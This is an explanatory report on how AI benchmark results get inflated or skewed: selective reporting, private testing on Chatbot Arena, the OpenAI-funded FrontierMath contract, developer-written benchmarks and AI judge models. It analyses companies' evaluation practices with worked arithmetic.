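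Papers on forecasting typically use three to six datasets. By choosing which four datasets to report, a researcher could present 6 of the 13 methods (46%) as the best and 10 of them (77%) as one of the best three. In any single ranking, only one method (8%) can come first and three (23%) can make the top three. With three datasets, the shares rise to 54% and 92%. Even with six, 77% of the methods can still reach the top three.

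There are 715 ways to choose four datasets from 13, and some methods perform much better on some datasets than on others. Informer, a neural network method, ranked anywhere from first to last, and a researcher could present it as the best on up to five well-chosen datasets. The performance of ETS, an older statistical method, varied much less.

These figures show what a determined cherry-picker could do, but not how often anyone does it. Roque and colleagues also count random choices as cherry-picking, since a researcher who uses four datasets to save computing time may by luck get a set that favors their method. AI companies have far more benchmarks to choose from, but a language model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. A weak language model would therefore probably be harder to present as the best than a weak forecasting method would.

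*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) shows that a bad method can look good when researchers choose which results to report. It proposes comparing two series of measurements after throwing away the first quarter of each, which is a deliberately silly idea. This method beat the standard one on all 20 datasets reported, because the researchers had picked those 20 from a much larger collection. On the full collection it was clearly not a good idea. The paper also mentions a real study that used 48 of 85 available datasets without explaining why. Outsiders can't tell whether such a choice was fair, because they don't know whether the researchers made it before or after seeing the results.

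### Choosing among versions of one system

Near the end of training, a developer often has several candidate versions of a model that are about equally good. If it tests them all and publishes only the highest score, that score will be too high on average, because it is likely to be partly due to luck.

Suppose there are N equally good versions, and each one's score is the true level plus an independent random error with standard deviation s. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that one score is less than z × s above the true level is Φ(z), which statistical tables list. The chance that all N scores are below that point is Φ(z) multiplied by itself N times. The best score is equally likely to be above or below the point where this chance is one half:

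Φ(z)^N = 1/2, so Φ(z) = (1/2)^(1/N)

For 10 versions, Φ(z) is 0.933, which gives a z of 1.5. For 27 versions it is 0.975, which gives 1.95. The average best score is slightly higher than this midpoint:

| Versions tested | Average excess of the best score | Excess if s is 10 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56s | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54s | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00s | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25s | 22 |

The first few versions add the most to the excess, and going from 10 versions to 50 raises it by less than half. Making the test four times as long halves s and therefore the excess. On a fixed benchmark, all the versions answer the same questions, so some of the luck in their scores is shared and the excess is smaller than in the table.

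In practice, versions differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose the true levels of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the random error is still 10. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 22, the square root of 20² + 10², and the winner will score about 45 points above the average version. Of this lead, 20² ÷ (20² + 10²), or 80%, is real, so the winner is about 36 points better than the average version and got the other 9 or so from luck.

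### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

This arithmetic became the subject of a public dispute in 2025 over Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became one of the most influential rankings of language models. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 20 points should win about 53% of their contests, and one that leads by 100 points should win about 64%.

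In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies were testing many unreleased models on Arena under false names. Between January and March 2025 they identified 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. A separate ranking for models that interpret images had 16 more from Meta. They found none from academic laboratories. Arena published scores only for models that became public, so a company could test many versions without disclosing the disappointing results.

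The researchers tried the practice themselves. They entered two identical copies of a model without telling Arena, and the copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other companies' models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so the 17-point gap is ordinary luck. A company could still have published the higher score. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Some of that gap probably reflects a real difference in what voters liked.

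Private testing also gave companies more data, because each extra version collected prompts from visitors. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data on the site. A company can use this data to train models that suit Arena's voters.

Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also enters models on the site, so they had a stake in showing that the ranking favoured larger rivals. They disclosed this. Their stake is a reason to check their interpretation, but Arena did not deny that companies tested many versions in private.

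Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and a version of one of the models, Maverick, took second place on Arena's leaderboard. People could only download a different version. In a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customised to appeal to human voters. Arena said it would add the downloadable version to the ranking and change its rules.

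Luck can explain only a small part of this case. If s was about 10 points, testing 27 equally good versions would have added about 20 points. The more serious problem was that voters had judged a model that customers couldn't get. *The Benchmark Trap* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. If so, the published scores reflected a combination of abilities that no single model had. LeCun made the remark in an interview and didn't specify which models or benchmarks he meant.

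### Arena's reply and its policy in 2026

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the organisers, then called LMArena, argued that private testing had a small effect. They estimated that it would raise a score by about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. This is plausible, because with 3,000 votes the standard error, s, should be about 6 points, and the highest score among 50 equally good versions would then be about 14 points too high on average.

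Singh and colleagues had simulated a much larger effect, which their paper gives as about 100 points with 10 versions in one place and about 50 points with 20 versions in another. Random error in the votes can't produce gains that large, so the simulated versions must differ a lot. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the size of these differences arbitrarily. It also argued that any substantial gain had to come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best one.

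That argument works if the company releases the version it tested and if Arena's voters want the same things as the company's customers, but it doesn't justify hiding the other scores. LMArena also said the bias shrinks to zero as new votes come in. If LMArena adds the new votes to the old ones, an 11-point bias from 3,000 votes falls to about 5 points after another 3,000 and to about 1 point after another 27,000. But a company announces its ranking on launch day, when the bias is largest.

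The two sides also disagreed about whether the practice was secret. LMArena pointed out that it had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and that any company could enter as many versions as the site had room for. But it promised to "explicitly state" in future that companies may test multiple versions, which suggests the rules hadn't made this clear. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* includes such a statement. As evidence of fair treatment, LMArena said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. At least four of those nine were part of the experiment Singh and colleagues ran to study private testing.

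*The Leaderboard Illusion* made five recommendations. The table compares them with the rules in Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, using a version from the second half of 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Arena gives the results for unreleased models only to the company, which can also withdraw a model during testing |
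| Limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Choose contests that reduce the uncertainty in the ranking | Public models are usually equally likely to appear, with some adjustments |
| List every retired model | Yes |

Arena also made other changes. If a company tested a model anonymously before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. In 2025, Arena had promised this only for companies that tested more than 10 models in parallel, but it had specified 2,000 new votes, while the later rules give no number. A company that offers a model on Arena shortly before its general release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. This directly addresses the Llama 4 problem. Companies also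 can't stop the test of a model that is already public.

The April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also let a company choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the visitor's question. The later version omits the sentence allowing this.

Arena has become a company, and it has more money at stake now than it did during the dispute. In June, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that its paid evaluation service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. In October, Arena raised $200 million from investors at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The investment research firm Sacra says that Arena's customers include AI laboratories and pay according to how many contests,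 votes and prompts they use.

Arena therefore earns more when laboratories test more, and strict limits on private testing could cost it money if they applied to paid tests. Arena says in its funding announcement that the world needs a neutral third party and that it is taking on this role (quoted in Chinese in IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026). It has a strong reason to stay neutral, because a ranking that people thought was for sale would lose most of its value. But this deters visible favouritism more than small choices that few people notice.

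Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* gives an example of the discretion Arena still has. In September 2026, Arena changed how it scores steerability, which had measured whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. The old formula gave no credit to models that got things right the first time, and Arena noted that the newest leading models had this advantage. The change is sensible, but it probably also helps the companies with the strongest models, and some of those companies may be Arena's customers. Because Arena published its reason, outsiders can judge the change.

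### Weak competitors and convenient settings

A developer can also make its system look better, without changing the system's score, by choosing which other systems to compare it with. If a new system scores 70, the best existing system scores 75 and an older one scores 60, comparing the new system only with the older one makes it look like a 10-point advance. The trials that gave rival antipsychotic drugs at unhelpful doses made a similarly weak comparison.

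Roque and colleagues cite a 2009 study of search software by Armstrong and others, which found that many papers reported gains over weak baselines without beating the best earlier results. They also describe a 2022 study by Zeng and others that compared elaborate forecasting models with a very simple one. The simple model won on several datasets, so the elaborate models had probably looked impressive in earlier papers partly because those papers left the simple one out. A researcher with no product to sell can make this mistake by copying the list of comparison models from the previous paper.

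Test settings also affect results, and the fair choice is sometimes unclear. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuses some questions because of its safety rules, and Anthropic offers an option that passes those questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top in outside tests that used this option. Its standing dropped significantly where testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately, although on an index from the testing company Vals AI, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only slightly. The combined score is more useful to a customer who will use the option, but someone who wants to know what Fable 5 can do by itself needs a score that leaves out Opus 4.8's answers.

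### What companies feature at launch

In early September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out within days of each other. The companies featured different tests:

| Test | Where it appeared | New model's score | Score of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | OpenAI's opening paragraphs | 98% | 83% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (abstract reasoning) | OpenAI's opening paragraphs | 99.9% | 7.8% |
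| ExploitBench (cybersecurity) | OpenAI's opening paragraphs | 100% | Not given there |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research) | First row of Anthropic's table | 52.6% | 22.4% |

OpenAI's choices of tests come from its *GPT-6 Astra*, and Anthropic's come from a guide by the software company Vellum that follows the original order of the launch table. OpenAI's older scores on the first two tests come from The Next Web (2026).

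The three tests in OpenAI's opening don't include the one Anthropic put first. A reader of both openings would learn that each new model did very well, but couldn't tell which was better at anything. OpenAI did publish a result on a science test, but less prominently. The Next Web reports that Astra scored 64.6% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol 22.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score matches the one in Anthropic's table, so this is very likely the same test. If so, Astra beat Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by 12 points, and OpenAI left that result out of its opening in favour of three nearly perfect scores.

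Anthropic gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same 22.4% score that OpenAI did, which is also evidence that Anthropic treated its competitor fairly. The comparison was out of date within days, but Anthropic could hardly have tested a model that wasn't available yet.

Companies choose which customers to quote as well as which tests to report. OpenAI quotes an employee of the legal AI company Harvey and one from the trading firm Jane Street, who says that Astra leads on the firm's internal coding benchmarks. These customers may be a better guide than any public benchmark to whether the model is useful for their work. But readers can't see the tests, and the quotations have the same weakness as Epic's examples of successful hospitals.

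Launch announcements may differ in the tests they report for innocent reasons. A test can no longer show progress once models score close to the maximum. A model now scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, so the test's absence from OpenAI's next announcement would mean little. Some tests turn out to be faulty, which is one reason OpenAI gave for abandoning the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. A company that wants scientists as customers has good reason to lead with a science test, and a company may not have time to run a benchmark that came out the week before its launch.

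Comparing the tests a company reports across several launches is more informative than looking at any one list. If a company drops a test when every leading model scores close to 100%, the test is probably no longer useful for comparing them. Readers should be more suspicious when the company's own model has fallen behind on the dropped test and scores still have room to rise. Outsiders often can't supply the missing scores, given how few results Reuel and colleagues could check against a second source.

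### Contracts that forbid publication

A vendor can also stop its customers from publishing what they find. The best-known example is the DeWitt clause, named after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. He helped create an early database benchmark and published results in 1983 in which Oracle's product did badly. Oracle then changed its licence to bar customers from publishing benchmark results without its permission, and other database companies adopted similar terms.

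Vendors can defend such a clause by arguing that databases are hard to set up, so an inexperienced tester or a rival could publish an unfairly low score. This is a real problem, but a vendor could deal with it by requiring testers to publish their settings. A veto lets the vendor suppress good tests along with bad ones. Suppose ten customers test a product whose true score is 70, with random errors of 5 points, and the vendor allows only the five highest results to be published. Those results will average about 74, even though every customer was honest and the vendor ran no tests itself.

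Some AI services have similar terms. For *IB²*, which describes Iterate.ai's tests of business AI systems, Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) read the public terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and the other services they had used. They did this in August and September 2026. One service, a company that runs openly available models for customers, expressly prohibits benchmarking. They found no explicit ban on publishing comparisons like theirs in the other public terms, though they warn that private contracts may differ. The check covered only the services used in one study, so it can't show how common such bans are across the industry.

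Stenstrom and colleagues ran the same model through three hosting services and published the scores, but withheld the name of one service. The model scored 26 on DeepInfra, which accepted only four images per request when some tasks needed 13, and 62 on CoreWeave, which cut off very long answers. It scored 68 on the unnamed service. They tested each service only once, so the gap between 62 and 68 may be due to chance. The ban hid the name of the service with the highest score, so the company missed some good publicity. This was worse for customers, who can't use the result to choose that service. Other researchers also can't repeat the test without knowing which service to use.

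## Benchmarks written or paid for by AI developers

An AI company can influence a benchmark long before anyone runs it. It may write the benchmark, pay for it, own the questions or invest in the organisation behind it, and sometimes one company does several of these. Each relation gives the company different powers:

| The developer... | It can... | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| writes the benchmark | choose tasks and a scoring rule that suit its models, practise before anyone else, and decide when to publish or retire the benchmark | OpenAI and GDPval |
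| pays for it | choose which skill it covers and limit what its makers disclose | OpenAI and FrontierMath |
| owns the questions | try unreleased models on them and keep them from rivals | OpenAI and FrontierMath |
| invests in the organisation that runs it | influence its managers and budget, and perhaps learn about rivals' plans | Meta and Scale AI |

A company may have these powers and never use them, or have some without the others. For example, a contract can let a company pay for a benchmark without seeing any questions. A note saying that a company "supported" a benchmark is therefore not very informative. It matters more who has the answers, who else can get them and who can block publication.

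### The FrontierMath contract

FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours, and sometimes days, to solve. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, paid mathematicians to write the problems. It approached several possible funders before reaching a deal with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI owned the problems and had the solutions to all but 50 of them. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved.

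Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as its funder. It says it had already asked for permission to disclose the funding, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before announcing its o3 model on 20 December. Epoch AI then made the partnership public, but it didn't say until January 2025 that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

This upset some of the mathematicians. They had signed confidentiality agreements to stop the problems from leaking, and many had assumed that no AI company would get the answers. Critics argued that some of the mathematicians would have refused to take part if they had known who was paying.

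Epoch AI accepted much of the criticism. Its contract prevented it from naming OpenAI, but it could have told contributors that the sponsor was an AI company, and it failed to tell many of them. It promised to tell future contributors, before they started work, who was funding a benchmark and who could see the data.

OpenAI had also promised not to train its models on the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that this agreement was verbal. Outsiders had no way to check it, and it didn't obviously cover everything that might raise a score. A company could keep such a promise and still test 20 versions of a model on the problems, then release the one that did best. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said that the company hadn't used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3. This is plausible, because OpenAI had held the problems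 for a few months at most.

*The Benchmark Trap* argues that a deal like this "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". That seems too strong. Under the deal, readers had to take OpenAI's word for its score, a serious fault in a benchmark that looked independent, but Epoch AI was still free to test the same models and publish its results.

### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

OpenAI said in December 2024 that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, when most rival models scored around 2%. Nobody could check the claim independently because Epoch AI was still preparing the held-out set, the problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't get. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the public release of o3, which scored about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*.

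The two tests differed in at least three ways. First, they used different versions of o3. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying that the company had changed o3 since December to make it cheaper to run and more useful in general.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may also have given the model more computing time or a better scaffold, the software that lets a model run code and check its work. The problems differed as well, since OpenAI used an early set of 180 and Epoch AI used a later set of 290.

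The change of problems can't explain the whole drop if the later set included the earlier one. A score of 25% on 180 problems means o3 solved 45. If it had solved the same 45 and none of the 110 new ones, it would still have scored 16%. The rest of the drop must then come from the model, the settings or chance.

This means that OpenAI's customers couldn't ordinarily get the performance it had advertised for o3, much as with the version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in Chatbot Arena. None of this shows that access to the solutions helped o3. OpenAI's figures for a smaller model, o3-mini, were also higher than Epoch AI's, and *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch AI as saying that it lacked "full insight" into OpenAI's methods.

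### Results on the held-out problems

The held-out problems are a better test of whether access to the answers helps. If OpenAI's models have learned the solutions, they should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the held-out ones.

FrontierMath has a main set of problems, called Tiers 1–3, and a smaller, harder set called Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports how much of the benchmark's first version OpenAI had. Excluding a few public examples, OpenAI had all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, with their solutions, but neither the problems nor the solutions for the other 20.

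The same post reports how GPT-5.4 Pro did on each part. The figures for two earlier models come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4: Battle Royale* and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*:

| Model and problems | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, where it did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (best of two attempts) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
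| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems that OpenAI didn't have. One would expect the opposite if OpenAI had trained them on the solutions, and Epoch AI saw no evidence of over-fitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's results.

The 20 held-out problems may be easier than the other 28, which could hide a small advantage from having the solutions to those 28. For example, a model without the solutions might have solved 10% of the 28 and 50% of the 20. If access to the solutions raised the first figure to 18%, the results would match GPT-5.2 Pro's. Testing three models doesn't rule this out, because they all faced the same 48 problems.

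On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 percentage points higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the held-out problems. Epoch AI notes that the difference isn't statistically significant. With 53 held-out problems, the margin of error is about 15 points, so the true advantage could be zero or 20 points. These results make large-scale cheating on Tier 4 unlikely, but they can't rule out a modest benefit on Tiers 1–3 or Tier 4.

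OpenAI also had the wording of the 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, so it could in principle have paid mathematicians to solve them. The Tier 4 problems were better protected, but Epoch AI has to send a model the questions to test it. Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro by typing all 48 questions into the ChatGPT website, so they passed through OpenAI's computers.

Epoch AI was more careful with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It ran the model on another company's servers to keep the problems secure, which was possible because DeepSeek lets anyone download its models. OpenAI keeps its best models on its own systems, so testing them requires some trust in OpenAI.

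### Epoch AI's own choices

Epoch AI takes money from companies whose models it tests. xAI, for example, paid it to evaluate Grok 4 and gave it computing credits. Epoch AI says that it signed no confidentiality agreement and publishes every result. It reported that Grok 4 solved only 2% of Tier 4, which is some evidence that the payment didn't buy a good result.

Epoch AI handled some technical failures differently for different models. Network errors and time-outs interrupted Grok 4 on 8 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, and Epoch AI generally marked these as wrong. When GPT-5.2 Pro ran into time-outs about six months later, Epoch AI ran the test by hand, and the model scored a record 31%.

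Rerunning the 8 problems disrupted by errors would probably not have raised Grok 4's score, since it had solved only about 1 of the other 40. A suspicious reader could still see favouritism towards the benchmark's funder, but Epoch AI also had a reason to please xAI, a paying customer, and it explained on its website how it had handled the errors in both cases.

While checking GPT-5.2 Pro's answers, Epoch AI found faults affecting two problems. It regraded old answers to one of them and reran the other on every model that had scored above 10%. Only OpenAI's models scored higher as a result. The procedure was fair, but finding the faults this way may have helped OpenAI a little, because people are more likely to notice a fault that affects the model they are examining.

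Far more faults turned up later. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark after correcting 135 of the original 350 problems and removing 12, which left 338. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models, while the ranking stayed much the same. The faults had therefore made AI look worse at mathematics than it was, but had not given any one company much of an advantage.

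### FrontierMath today

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now displays a notice that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, with a link to a conflict-of-interest statement. Despite this access, OpenAI was no longer in the lead when the second version came out. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

OpenAI retook the lead on Tier 4 in September with GPT-6 Astra, for which it reported 98%. Its announcement also listed scores for other models, some of which changed after publication. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on one test started at 87.8%, fell to 78% within three hours and rose to 83% the next day. The score for OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 83% to 80.5% and back.

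The test is very likely FrontierMath Tier 4, which now has 41 private problems. The percentages match 36, 32, 34 and 33 solved out of 41. Since OpenAI has only some of the problems, the scores probably came from Epoch AI's tests, and the changes may just reflect different runs or settings. Astra was ahead throughout, but its lead over Fable 5.1 went from 10 points to 20 within three hours, and then to 15.

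Epoch AI has changed its terms for newer work. Its *FrontierMath: Open Problems* describes a benchmark of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. A grant from Schmidt Sciences supported the benchmark. Each problem comes with a program that checks proposed solutions. AI companies can pay to use these programs, but Epoch AI has committed to offering them to everyone on the same terms and never exclusively.

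This removes the main fault of the earlier contract, and there are no known solutions to leak. A company that pays gets an advantage over one that doesn't, because its model can try thousands of answers and find out immediately whether any work. But a rival can buy the same access, which it couldn't with FrontierMath.

### Benchmarks that companies wrote themselves

OpenAI has also written benchmarks and revised other people's. In August 2024 it released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks from an academic coding benchmark. OpenAI had paid software developers to remove tasks with unclear instructions or unfair tests. AI companies soon treated SWE-bench Verified as the standard test of coding ability.

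In February 2026, OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct code. A company that can declare its own benchmark obsolete could do so just as a rival overtakes it. But the tasks are public, so outsiders can check OpenAI's reasons. The second reason was also an admission that OpenAI's own cleaning of the benchmark had missed many faulty tests.

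GDPval is a benchmark owned entirely by OpenAI. It covers work from 44 occupations, such as writing reports and preparing spreadsheets, and human experts judge the results. To OpenAI's credit, it published GDPval in September 2025 with results that placed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 first, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came first on a later OpenAI benchmark, FrontierScience, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*. The benchmark has one set of olympiad-style science problems and another at research level. OpenAI also wrote HealthBench, a medical benchmark that uses an AI model as the grader.

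Google researchers published Humanity's First Exam in November 2026. Its 544 questions are easy for people, and the researchers built them from questions that some AI model had got wrong. This method could hurt or help Google's models, depending on which models' mistakes the researchers started from. It can't have made much difference at the top, because the best five of the 18 models all scored between 96% and 98% on a single try. It could have mattered more for the stricter score, which requires a model to be right consistently, because the top five averaged 86% on that.

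Cognition, which sells AI coding tools, launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. It grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them, a standard that METR found much harder to meet than passing automated tests. Cognition benefits if customers come to judge coding tools by a benchmark it designed. In November, Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest among the models Anthropic chose to compare.

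Iterate.ai left its own systems out of IBIB but may still have influenced the ranking through its choice of tasks. Stenstrom and colleagues acknowledge that the company built the 128 tasks around its own products. Rivals with similar priorities will therefore tend to score better than those that have concentrated on other things.

The company paid the full cost of running the models, about $246, and accepted no free credits from their makers. It also gave the makers no chance to respond before publication. They might have objected to counting failed responses as wrong answers. Leaving those responses out moves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna into first place. Stenstrom and colleagues have a good reason for counting them, since a business can't use an answer it doesn't receive, and they published both versions of the ranking.

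### Meta's investment in Scale AI

In June 2025, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, and Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work. Scale AI mostly sells training data to AI companies, including several of Meta's competitors. It had also created the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit.

The exam came out in January 2025, five months before the deal, so Meta's investment can't have influenced the original questions. It could influence later decisions, such as which questions to correct or remove, although the Center for AI Safety has a say in these too.

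Meta's investment in Scale AI matters more for SEAL, a set of rankings that Scale AI runs by itself. The company keeps the test questions secret and publishes little about how it chose them. It now has a reason to want Meta's models to do well, and outsiders can't tell whether this affects its choices.

Google and OpenAI, both customers of Scale AI, moved to end their work with the company soon after its deal with Meta, without waiting for evidence of harm. They were probably worried less about unfair rankings than about Meta learning what data they were buying, which could reveal what they planned to build next. A benchmark organisation can pose the same risk if it tests models before release.

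### Evidence that writing a benchmark helps

There is a reasonable case for letting developers write benchmarks. They employ many of the people who understand the models best, see every day where the models fail, and can afford the work. Epoch AI says that a benchmark like FrontierMath takes substantial resources, and its search for funders had ended with OpenAI. Companies will build tests for their own use anyway, so the alternative to a benchmark like GDPval may be an internal test that nobody else sees.

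A benchmark written by an AI developer can favor that developer's models even if nobody cheats by training them on its questions. People who write a benchmark tend to choose tasks that their own company cares about, and their colleagues are probably training the next model to do the same things. The model then does well because it and the benchmark both reflect one company's idea of useful work.

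A ranking alone can't show whether a benchmark favors the company that made or funded it. That company's model may come first because it is the best model, and a rival's win doesn't rule out an advantage for the company. If Anthropic's model is 15 points better than OpenAI's at some kind of work, and OpenAI's choice of tasks adds 10 points to its own model's score, Anthropic still wins by 5. The results of GDPval and the second version of FrontierMath therefore show only that any advantage was too small to put OpenAI first.

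A company's results on its own benchmark are more useful when compared with its results on other people's tests of the same skill. If its models usually rank third on tests of office work but first on the office benchmark it wrote, that suggests the benchmark favors them, particularly if the pattern holds for several models.

Benchmarks have to measure the same skill before a difference in their results can suggest developer influence. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Epoch AI's combined index of mathematics benchmarks but trails Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering. Claude models have generally been stronger at software than at mathematics, so it would be a mistake to attribute this difference to OpenAI's role in FrontierMath.

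Held-out problems allow a more direct test of whether access to a benchmark raises a developer's scores, provided that other companies' models are also tested on both sets of problems. Suppose OpenAI's model solves 60% of the problems OpenAI has and 45% of the held-out ones, while rivals' models solve 50% and 45%. The rivals' gap of 5 points suggests that the held-out problems are slightly harder. OpenAI's gap is 15 points, so access may have added about 10 points to its model's score. Without the rivals' scores, nobody can separate the effect of access from the difference in difficulty.

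A dated record of how the author chose the tasks would also help. If a company fixed its list of tasks before testing any models, it can't have used the results to pick tasks that its own model won, though it could still have guessed which tasks those would be.

### Private questions and public methods

Keeping the questions secret is one way to limit a developer's advantage. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, cites an example of what can happen when questions are public. GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 older problems from a programming competition website, but none of 10 recent ones. It had presumably seen the older problems, or their solutions, in training.

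Secrecy can also stop companies from concentrating on whatever a test rewards most. Truong and colleagues draw here on economic models in which an employer doesn't tell workers how much each part of the job will count, so a cautious worker has to put some effort into every part. Similarly, an AI company that doesn't know whether a test will emphasize coding or mathematics has a reason to improve both.

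People who rely on a secret test have to trust whoever runs it, and that organisation may sell consulting or access to the companies it ranks. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a benchmark's questions, answers and exact scoring rules private, while publishing an account of what it is supposed to measure and evidence that it does so.

They take the SAT, an American university entrance exam, as their model. Its questions are confidential, but the organisation that runs it publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict students' later grades. They also discuss the US government's tests of face recognition software, which compare companies' products on data that none of the companies has seen. They say Scale AI's SEAL also keeps its content private but, unlike the SAT, reveals little about its design.

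The distinction is helpful, but a benchmark's makers also need to disclose who can see the private content. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI publishes the instructions it gives to models, the limits on their computing and 12 sample problems, and keeps the rest of the questions secret. That is close to what Truong and colleagues recommend, yet one of the competitors had most of the answers. The face recognition tests avoid this problem because the companies taking part get none of the data.

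Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Epoch AI took about a year and a half to publish corrections to the faults that affected 42% of FrontierMath, and outsiders couldn't help because they couldn't see the math problems. Publishing everything doesn't guarantee quick corrections, though. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified were public from the start, and OpenAI took just as long to announce that many of the tests were faulty.

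Some questions can be public without revealing their answers. In September 2026, Epoch AI released 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Models have to prove or disprove each one in a form that a computer can check. Nobody knew a solution to any of them in August 2026, so a model whose training data end before then can't have memorised one.

Solutions will appear over time, and later models will learn from them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* proposes leaving out any problem solved before a model's training data cutoff and comparing all models on the rest. This doesn't require trusting a funder's promises, but it does depend on companies reporting their cutoff dates accurately. Each solved problem also leaves fewer for the next comparison.

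## AI models as graders and developer-owned testing software

An AI company can also supply the grader. Human experts grade the work in OpenAI's GDPval, but their time is expensive, so many benchmarks use AI models as judges instead. These judges often come from a company whose models the benchmark ranks.

### How a judge model works

A judge model is usually an ordinary language model with a prompt that tells it to grade answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compare three ways of doing this:

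- In a pairwise comparison, the judge gets two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins.
- In direct assessment, the judge gets one answer and gives it a number.
- In rubric grading, the judge gets one answer and a list of criteria, and decides whether the answer meets each one.

The result of a pairwise comparison can depend on which answer comes first, so careful testers run each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) did this and found that the judges changed their choice in 55% of pairs, which it counted as ties.

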